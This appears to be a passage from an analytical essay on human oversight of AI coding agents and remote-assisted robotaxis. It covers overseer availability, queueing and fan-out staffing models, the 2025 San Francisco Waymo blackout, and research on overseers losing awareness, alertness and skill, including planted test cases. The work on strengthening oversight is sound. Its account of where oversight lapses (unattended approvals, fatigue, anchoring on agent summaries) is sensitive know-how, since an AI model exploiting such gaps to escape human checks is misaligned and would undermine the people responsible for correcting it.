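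People also seem to pay more attention to questions that deserve it. According to Anthropic, the same users who accept 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Someone who clicks through routine prompts may still be at the desk and reading carefully when the agent presents a plan.

But an interruption shows only that someone was there at that moment. In the other 91% of turns, the record is the same whether the user watched throughout and was satisfied or had left the room. An overseer could interrupt several 45-second turns in a morning and be away for the one that lasts 45 minutes. The interruption figures also come from interactive sessions, so they are little help in judging jobs that run overnight with nobody expected at the keyboard.

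### How long agents wait for an answer

In its February study, Anthropic timed each turn until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The overseer's time to respond to a question begins when the turn ends. The study therefore shows how long people leave Claude Code to work, but not how long they take to answer its questions.

Researchers who study the computing demands of coding agents have measured the gaps between turns, because a waiting session ties up memory. In the Copilot records, Liu and colleagues found a median gap of three to four minutes, depending on which computing resource they timed, and 5% of gaps lasted longer than 75 to 90 minutes. They also report a median user idle time of 25 minutes, but they plot it by session, so it may not be comparable with the gaps between turns.

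Waiting for the user took up 80% of the median session with more than one turn. This agrees well with the earlier finding that coding sessions are typically active for only a fifth of their lifetime. Zhu and colleagues put the human share of total session time higher, at 92.3%, though it fell to 64.3% when they capped each gap at an hour.

None of these figures measures availability, because they include every pause before the user's next message, and often the agent had finished and needed no answer. A developer who reads the result, goes to lunch and then asks for something new is recorded as taking an hour to reply. SyFI TraceLab times each message from the last recorded event of any kind, so a message sent while the agent is still working can count as a very short wait. Response times to real escalations could therefore be shorter or longer than these figures.

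The closest thing to a direct measurement is the duration of calls to AskUserQuestion, a tool Claude Code can use to ask its user a question. Zhu and colleagues recorded 784 uses and note that they can take minutes to finish. In the larger pool, SyFI TraceLab reports that these questions take seconds to minutes, compared with a median of 27 milliseconds for reading a file. These times are encouraging, but they exclude tool calls with no recorded duration, which probably include questions nobody answered. The distribution may therefore make users look more available than they were.

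The public data give only an upper bound on how many tool calls a person approves as they happen. SyFI TraceLab compared the total time Codex's tool calls took with the time the tools themselves ran. The difference includes any wait for approval, as well as technical delays. Its median was 0.16 seconds, and it was at most 0.31 seconds in 90% of calls. Hardly anyone can read and approve a command that quickly, so at least 90% of these calls probably ran without a person deciding on them at the time. The rest could include real approvals, but the dataset leaves out the events that would identify them.

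Companies can collect better data on their own overseers. Claude Code has a tracing feature, off by default, that logs the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time the tool takes to run, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide. A company could use the log's "blocked_on_user" spans to plot the distribution of waits by hour and weekday.

That would still miss questions the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of a turn. To time those, the company must also record whether the agent stopped because it needed an answer or because it had finished. Without that label, a question left unanswered overnight looks the same as a finished job that nobody checked until morning.

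## How many overseers a group of agents needs

An overseer can be at her desk and still be unavailable because she is busy with another agent's escalation. This becomes more likely when an employer responds to greater autonomy by giving each overseer more agents. The number she can handle depends on how often they escalate, how long each escalation takes, and whether escalations tend to arrive at the same time.

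### Fan-out

Robotics researchers took up this problem in the early 2000s under the name of fan-out, which Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, define as the number of robots that a person can effectively control. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated it from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. Jacob Crandall and colleagues wrote the relationship as

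fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can oversee. While one robot works alone, the person can help others in turn, so fan-out is the time a robot works alone divided by the time it then needs help, plus 1 for the robot itself. For agents that each work for ten hours and then need six minutes of help, fan-out is 600/6 + 1, or 101 agents.

An overseer could manage 101 agents only if each one called just as she finished with the one before. In practice calls overlap and some agents wait, so Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people controlling several drones, added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one or had not noticed that it needed her. In the example, an average wait of four minutes lowers fan-out from 101 agents to 61. But the wait depends on how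 many agents she has, so an employer needs another way to estimate it.

### One overseer with a queue

Suppose one overseer has forty agents. Each calls once every ten hours on average, at random and independently of the others, and a call takes her six minutes on average. She gets four calls an hour, which take up 40% of her time. If *s* is the average length of a call and *ρ* is the share of her time that calls take up, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of

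*s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

Here that is 6 × 0.4/0.6, or four minutes. The table shows what happens if the agents become ten times more autonomous, so that each calls once every hundred hours.

| | Calls per hour | Time she is busy | Average wait | Calls she starts on within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 agents, original autonomy | 4 | 40% | 4 min | 85% |
| 40 agents, tenfold autonomy | 0.4 | 4% | 15 sec | 99% |
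| 400 agents, tenfold autonomy | 4 | 40% | 4 min | 85% |
| 400 agents, tenfold autonomy, 12-minute calls | 4 | 80% | 48 min | 32% |

With the same forty agents, greater autonomy cuts the wait from four minutes to fifteen seconds. So greater autonomy makes an overseer more available, not less, if she stays at her post and the number of agents stays the same.

The improvement disappears if the employer raises the number of agents she oversees to 400, because she again gets four calls an hour. If the agents have also learned to settle the easy questions and the remaining calls take twelve minutes each, the average wait rises to 48 minutes. Calls have doubled in length, but the wait is twelve times as long because she has much less free time to catch up. The formula assumes that call lengths vary widely. If every call took exactly twelve minutes, the average wait would be 24 minutes, which is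 still too long for many calls.

An employer who looks only at the agents' output might miss the longer waits for the overseer. Under the original arrangement, each agent spends about 1.6% of its time waiting for the overseer or being helped. With 400 agents and twelve-minute calls, this falls to 1% because each agent stops so rarely. The agents are more productive, yet two-thirds of their calls now wait more than ten minutes. Fan-out is a reasonable guide to how many agents keep an overseer fully occupied, but a poor guide to whether she can answer an urgent call in time.

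If calls take twelve minutes, the employer could assign the overseer 125 agents and keep the average wait at four minutes. A tenfold increase in autonomy would then let each overseer supervise about three times as many agents, rather than ten times as many.

### Why large teams usually run well

Ten overseers with forty agents each have ten separate queues, so one of them may have three calls waiting while a colleague has none. If they share all 400 agents, a call has to wait only when all ten are busy. Call centres estimate how often this happens with a formula named after the telephone engineer Agner Erlang. Let *N* be the number of overseers and *A* the average workload, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. The probability that a call has to wait is

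*X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *X*),

where *X* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*). The average wait over all calls is this probability multiplied by *s*/(*N* − *A*).

Forty calls an hour at six minutes each are enough work to occupy four overseers full-time. When ten overseers work separately, the average call waits four minutes. If they are pooled, fewer than one call in a hundred waits, and the average wait drops to about half a second. With only five pooled overseers, the average wait would be 3.3 minutes, which is still shorter than with ten working separately.

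Pooling works because random highs and lows partly cancel out. With a workload of 4, the number of calls in progress typically varies by about 2 either way, or half the average. With a workload of 400, it varies by about 20, or 5%. A large team can therefore stay busy most of the time and still answer quickly.

But an overseer in a pool is less likely to know the task that an agent calls about. If the extra catching up raised the average call from six minutes to 7.5, calls would fill all of the five pooled overseers' time and the queue would keep growing.

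### When one event troubles many agents

All of these figures are for agents that call independently. Requests are correlated when one event causes many agents to call at once. For example, if all 400 agents use the same payment service, a change to its login rules might stop every one of them within a minute.

Ten pooled overseers who took the calls one by one would need four hours to answer them all, and the average wait would be almost two hours. Ten separate overseers with forty agents each would take just as long, because pooling doesn't help when no overseer is idle. The team of five, which looked efficient on an ordinary day, would need eight hours. The overseers would do much better if they noticed the shared cause and gave all 400 agents the same answer.

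*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) models the staffing of a remote support centre for driverless cars whose work arrives in batches. In the system it describes, a car approaching a difficult situation sends the centre many simulated versions of what might happen next, and a different person can answer each one. A batch is therefore mainly a set of questions about one car, though the paper also mentions bursts of calls and groups of cars travelling together as other possible sources.

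Daw and colleagues ask how many people the centre needs to keep the chance that nobody is free at 0.1%. If calls become more frequent, the number rises less than proportionally. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles a year as drivers around Minneapolis, but the centre would need only about 1.8 times as many people to serve them. But if batches of calls double in size, it needs exactly twice as many people. Daw and colleagues warn that a manager who treats batches as a higher rate of single calls will always hire too few.

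Suppose a centre has 100 questions in progress on average. If they arrive singly, the standard deviation is 10, and 130 people would cover the average plus three standard deviations. If the same number of questions arrives in batches of twenty, the standard deviation is about 32 by Daw and colleagues' formula, and the centre needs about 197 people. This method is approximate and becomes less reliable as batches become rarer, as they would at a centre for very autonomous cars.

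No realistic number of remote operators could cover an event that affects a whole city. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a future United States in which all cars drive themselves. Waymo's test cars in California handed back control once every 397 hours in 2018. If each car needed help at that rate, for five minutes each time, Erlang's formula gives a national workforce of 19,072 remote operators working in shifts, or about one for every 600 cars on the road at a given moment.

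Goodall then imagines an emergency lockdown that stops automated driving in Boston, which could happen if the authorities jammed wireless signals or closed roads on digital maps. About 147,000 cars there would need a human driver at the same time, nearly eight for every remote operator in the country. Driving each car to its destination would also take an operator far longer than five minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

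A smaller event of this kind occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits in place for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. A single request adds little work, but on this evening many cars reached dark intersections at about the same time, and assistants fell behind.

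First responders reach Waymo through a separate telephone hotline, for example when a car is in their way. Hotline callers and cars waiting for confirmation were in different queues, and both had long delays that evening. Waymo (2026) described what happened to the cars in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, which also covers the police, the fire department and 911 dispatchers. The table compares the two accounts.

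| Time | Cars and remote assistance | First responders and the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights fail; cars cope without notable trouble | |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling the hotline |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down | |
| 5:28 pm | | Staff call about a car blocking an ambulance sent out at 5:14 |
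| 5:43 pm | | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Waymo continues parking and recalling cars | Reports of incidents involving driverless cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A stopped car also delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes staff left many others unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

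Waymo waited nearly an hour after requests surged before suspending its service. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than a fault in the cars' software, since the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers later told a city hearing that they had wanted to get passengers to their destinations and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

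### How many cars got stuck

At first Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had stopped. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Waymo representative cited trade secrets at a commission conference in January. Three weeks later the company disclosed that it had logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

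The figure of about 1,600 counts stoppages, not cars. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. If every car stopped at least once, the average was just under two stoppages each. Some later accounts, including those from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly refer to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

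Slow answers caused even fewer stoppages. According to Waymo, the 1,593 stoppages include cars held up by congestion or by other drivers, and nobody can be sure that a car needed help without reviewing its case. Waymo cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at one of those lights, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a two-minute stop.

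More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to go and retrieve the car, which SFCTA says happened at least 63 times. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two cars, but SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

These figures still don't show how available Waymo's assistants are. Waymo would need to publish how many requests its cars made and how long each request went unanswered. At the March hearing, its representatives also declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic.

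### What happened on the hotline

Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call, also mostly on hold, lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo directly. The trade magazine Mass Transit reports that he sent five texts in three hours, including one at 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine.

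The hotline had failed before under much lighter demand. SFMTA reports in a footnote that on 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The delays during the December blackout therefore can't all be blamed on a once-in-a-decade surge.

The dispatchers' calls were also few enough for a small team to handle. Thirty-one calls averaging five minutes, spread over five hours, would keep one person busy about half the time. By Erlang's formula, three people answering only these calls would have left fewer than one caller in fifty waiting. The true need would have been somewhat higher, since the calls did not arrive evenly and other callers may have used the line. But much of the recorded five minutes was time on hold, which a properly staffed line would have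 avoided.

At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. If so, callers with an emergency were waiting while staff handled requests to confirm that a car could cross an intersection. A company can prevent this by reserving a few people for the hotline, even if they are idle on most days. Waymo has since increased training for its hotline dispatchers and set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first.

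### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The total workforce must be larger, because the 70 are only the people on shift. They include a specialist team in the United States that works with emergency responders and handles the aftermath of collisions. Assistants answer particular questions rather than watching the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

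Nobody outside the company can tell from this ratio whether 70 assistants are enough. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road and each sends one request for help an hour. If each request takes one minute, an average of 50 assistants are busy and almost no car has to wait. If each takes two minutes, the cars need 100 assistants, so with only 70 the queue never clears.

Outsiders lack both of these numbers. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote assistants intervene. All seven refused to answer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's remote assistance.

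Much of the public argument has been about where the assistants work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines. A signal between a car and an overseas centre takes about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 milliseconds for a centre in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey regards longer delays as a safety risk. The extra tenth of a second may matter when a car needs guidance in moving traffic, but it makes no practical difference to a car that has been waiting at an intersection for several minutes. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that location played no part in the December delays, which is plausible if the problem was too many requests.

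### How a burst outruns the staff

The rates in this example are invented because the real ones are secret. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each asks for confirmation every six minutes, which makes 133 requests a minute. Seventy assistants who take one minute per request can answer 70 a minute, even if they ignore the rest of the fleet. After the first minute, 63 cars are waiting, and the queue keeps growing.

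In this example, the queue levels off at about 310 waiting cars, with another 70 getting an answer, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. Each request then waits about 4.4 minutes. So nearly half the cars are standing still at any moment, although each one needs only a minute of help.

Fan-out gives the same limit. A car that runs for six minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of seven, so 70 assistants can keep at most 490 cars moving. The company could end the backlog by parking 310 cars or by finding about 45 more assistants. It could also change the software so that cars ask for help half as often, which would raise the limit to 910 cars. Parking cars takes time when many are already stuck, and few companies can find 45 trained people during a blackout. Only the software change could take effect across the fleet within minutes, if the company has prepared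 for it.

Waymo chose this remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and its cars use that information to decide what to do at dark traffic lights. Cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", the company's product director told the hearing (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, which should help it act sooner. It has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents too, but gave no numbers at the hearing.

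Hickert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a different problem, where remote supervisors take over when driverless cars merge onto a highway. They find that preventing the need for supervision helps more than adding supervisors. If driverless cars already on the highway adjust their speed to let others in, the number of supervisors needed per car falls as such cars become more common. But their supervisors deal with separate merges, so the result doesn't show how well a system would cope with a citywide event.

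Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. That matters little if assistants were approving nearly every crossing at a dark traffic light. But if they sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake, a blackout is a bad time to lose those checks, because drivers may not take turns properly. To judge how much the checks matter, Waymo would need to know how often an assistant's answer had changed what a car did.

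A remedy for one kind of event may also fail in another. Writing for Stanford CIS, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the outage had cut wireless communications too, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance. More staff would not have helped, and a message to the fleet about the blackout could have helped only if it arrived before the connection failed. How the cars behaved without an answer, including whether they could stop somewhere safe, would have mattered more than how quickly assistants could respond. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications as well as overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews.

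Missy Cummings, who helped add waiting time to the fan-out formula, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

### California's 30-second rule

Four months after the blackout, California adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, had already required companies to have a telephone line with that response time by 1 July 2026.

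The rule covers the hotline, but the DMV's announcement mentions no time limit for answering a car's own request for help. A company could therefore answer every dispatcher's call within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited at dark traffic lights. The announcement includes new standards for licensing and training remote staff, but it gives no minimum number of assistants for a fleet of a given size.

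The ambulance crew needed someone to clear the road, which a quick answer alone doesn't do. According to the fire department, remote operators sometimes can't move a stopped vehicle, so a thirty-second phone call could still lead to a long wait for a tow truck.

Another part of the regulations addresses this more directly by letting local emergency officials declare an area off limits. Companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. A company whose cars need a person's confirmation to cross each intersection could struggle to meet that deadline during a blackout, which gives it a reason to reduce these requests or keep more people on call. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilized.

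## How to tell whether the person who answers is ready to decide

A timely answer helps only if it is right. An overseer's readiness to decide depends partly on what she knows about the task at that moment. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call this knowledge "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

Suppose the forty extra records in the booking company's old database are bookings that customers made after the agent began copying. The developer perceives the problem if she sees that the two totals differ. She understands it if she works out where the forty records came from, and she projects correctly if she realises that deleting the old database would destroy them. If she sees the totals but mistakes the extra records for duplicates, she will approve the deletion.

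Experimenters often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments and questioning the participant. A company can do something similar in a test call. After the overseer has read what she wants, but before she decides, the software asks her which step the agent has reached, why it stopped and what would happen if she said yes. A colleague then compares her answers with the log. The questions take a minute or two, so they don't suit real calls with short time limits.

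### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the human operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. The operator then has to handle abnormal events with less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must take over, so Bainbridge thought the operator would need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

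People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Software companies could face the same problem. A developer who has moved many databases by hand can compare the agent's work with their own, which a colleague who has only ever approved such moves can't do.

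Even a skilled operator needs time to form a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. During that time they formed predictions to use in later decisions. This takes longer than reading the dials, so someone who has to act at once can't do it.

Watching the automation all day doesn't fully solve the problem, because a control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Plants once required operators to keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

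### When the automation fails

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept an intermediate level of control lost less awareness than those who had handed over more of the task. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the program's results.

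Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both handled monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times so that the student could answer questions about the situation.

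The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated the options together, so sharing every part of a task isn't always the best way to keep a person involved. But automation usually helps while it works, and students working entirely by hand let the most boxes reach the centre.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports on a study of thirty people. They recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions, but they had higher situation awareness when the computer chose between the options. An overseer may therefore answer every question about the situation correctly and still struggle to take over, so a company has to let her try the work to find out whether she can do it.

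These experiments lasted minutes, long enough for people to lose track of a situation but far too short for them to lose a skill.

### The dispute over levels of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether more automation generally leaves people less prepared for a failure. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared this ranking with the ranking of the results. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

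| Outcome compared with the degree of automation | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

As automation increased, people tended to do better in normal operation and worse after taking over. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, so an employer can't use tau values to work out how many seconds or errors to expect.

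The pattern was much stronger in experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also help choose an action. Among these, the tau for taking over was −0.90, although at most four of the six experiments could have contributed to that figure. AI agents choose actions and carry them out, so on this evidence their overseers are badly placed to take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, dispute that such results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. They had studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator with four levels of automated procedures. The operators' situation awareness rose with automation, while their routine performance and workload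 showed no consistent change.

The nuclear results are good evidence against a universal loss of awareness, but they don't measure performance after a failure. Of the studies Jamieson and Skraaning compare in which professionals did their own kind of work, only one, with air traffic controllers, measured this. It found no effect, but one null result isn't enough to settle the question.

Even David Kaber, who had helped develop the ten levels, came to doubt how well the experiments supported them, although he wanted to refine the approach. Wickens defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) and argues that a simpler or more detailed version can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Practitioners have had trouble using it. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an American aviation working group, which found that several airlines had given up rigid definitions of levels because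 pilots switch individual functions on and off in many combinations. Users of coding agents do something similar when they let an agent run tests without approval but require approval for deletions. An employer therefore can't infer an overseer's readiness from an agent's level of automation and has to test the person.

### Finding out what has faded

An overseer may decide badly because she has lost track of the task, become less alert or lost the skill to do it. These problems have different remedies, so a test is more useful if it shows which of them she has.

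| What has faded | How long it takes | How it shows in her decisions | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the current task | Minutes | She decides well if she gets more time with the log | Time to read, a good handover |
| Alertness | Half an hour to several hours | She makes more mistakes late in a session | Rest, a different task |
| Skill | Months | She makes mistakes even when rested and unhurried | Doing the work herself |

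An overseer who watches an agent continuously understands its work better but gradually becomes less alert. Someone on call may be well rested, but she starts with no knowledge of the work and has to catch up.

### Restoring the picture

The agent can help by sending a handover summary with its call. If a summary had cut the developer's time on the log from 25 minutes to 10, she would have had 20 minutes to spare instead of 5.

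But the summary comes from the agent whose judgment she is supposed to check. If the agent has mistaken the new bookings for duplicates, its summary will probably describe them as duplicates. She may decide faster but be wrong more often. If summaries raise availability from 0.90 to 0.95 but lower readiness from 0.80 to 0.75, the share of calls with a timely and correct answer falls from 72% to about 71%.

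A safer summary contains evidence she can check quickly, such as the two totals and a few of the unmatched records. She could also write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming an opinion. It also suggests checking summaries against the raw record of what the agent did.

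A company can test its summaries by giving them to overseers in a random half of test cases and comparing speed and accuracy between the two halves. It would need about 200 cases in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90%. A smaller trial could still detect a large time saving or a summary that misleads nearly everyone.

### Staying alert

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied alertness by having people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, the share of jumps they missed rose by roughly ten percentage points. Citing this work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That is too strong as a general rule, since Mackworth's participants still caught most of the jumps, but the decline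 is a good reason not to rely on someone watching a quiet agent all night.

Rare problems are hard to spot even in a short session. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This is partly because a doubtful shape is less likely to be a tool when tools are rare, so people need stronger evidence before they report one. An overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may likewise dismiss a sign that would have worried her if more of the requests had been dangerous.

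Companies can rotate overseers so that nobody watches for too long, but each new overseer starts without knowing the state of the task. If each handover takes 15 minutes, with both overseers on duty, two-hour turns add 45 minutes of paid time to an eight-hour shift, or about 9%. Half-hour turns would add 225 minutes, or 47%.

Switching tasks may also help less than taking a break. In an experiment by Helton and Russell, rest restored people's vigilance more than switching to another task did. Mitchell and colleagues cite this experiment in support of enforced breaks.

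An employer can also let the overseer keep part of the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* describes a simulation with twelve professional pilots. When the computer found and identified the target but left the decision to fire to the pilot, the pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than they did under full automation. But these pilots had a real decision to make each time. An overseer who only clicks "approve" on hundreds of routine requests can become less careful, as the paid testers who approved dangerous commands did.

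### Keeping the skill

The clearest recent figures on skill loss come from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that may become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights such growths, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

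Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. An overseer of coding agents could run a small database migration herself on a copy of the data. Twenty minutes of practice would take about 4% of an eight-hour shift, but an agent that escalates during that time would wait ten minutes on average unless a colleague covers for her.

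A short period of manual work can restore attention. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. They missed many of the automation's failures during the first forty minutes. Some participants then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more failures than participants who had not done the task manually.

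That experiment doesn't show that ten minutes of manual work preserves a skill for months. To find out, an employer would have to give overseers comparable tasks without the agent every few months and track their results. It should vary the problems because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can train directly for unknown faults. Operators can still practise general ways of diagnosing a fault they haven't seen before. She also thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

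### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more, people get less practice at the underlying work and find it harder to follow what is happening. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on what overseers approve, tired overseers will teach the agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking less likely.

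The direct evidence on agents cited here comes mostly from studies of software developers and developers' own accounts. Experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some feel distant from the code they have to review, and others say the work is mind-numbing. This evidence shows that oversight can be superficial, but it doesn't show that the same developers were better at oversight before they started using agents.

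For lasting harm to people's abilities, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research from other settings, namely the colonoscopy study, experiments on older kinds of automation, and research on people who use chatbots to write essays or answer questions. The comparison is plausible, since an overseer of agents also stops doing work she used to do. But reviewing an agent's code could teach a developer new techniques. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to test overseers before and after several months of working with agents and compare them with similar people who kept working by hand.

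Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work proceeds. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers have rarely observed overseers at work over long periods. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

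Faas and colleagues then changed the tutors' software. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and the tutors liked being able to share examples with one another. They remained unsure whether their comments mattered, and the lecturer had used the comments to update the assistant only once. The study didn't measure whether the tutors became better or worse at spotting mistakes. But Bainbridge argued that people learn from seeing the results of their actions. If so, an overseer who never hears what happened after her decision has little chance to improve. The booking company could tell its developer the next morning whether the forty records were real bookings.

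### Planted cases

To test whether airport screeners are paying attention, software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the weapon wasn't real. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work in the same way. The software must ensure that nothing happens if the overseer approves a planted request.

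An overseer's score on planted dangerous requests can mislead. If she refuses 16 of 20, her true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. She could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the company has to count how many safe requests she refuses as well. Someone who refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 50% of safe ones is more cautious than a colleague who refuses 80% and 20%, but about as good at telling them apart.

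Planted cases can change how cautious an overseer is. Suppose she gets forty real requests a month and should refuse two of them. To her, approving a dangerous request is five times as bad as refusing a safe one. She does best to refuse when the signs she sees are at least *k* times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a safe one, where

*k* = (safe requests / dangerous requests) / 5.

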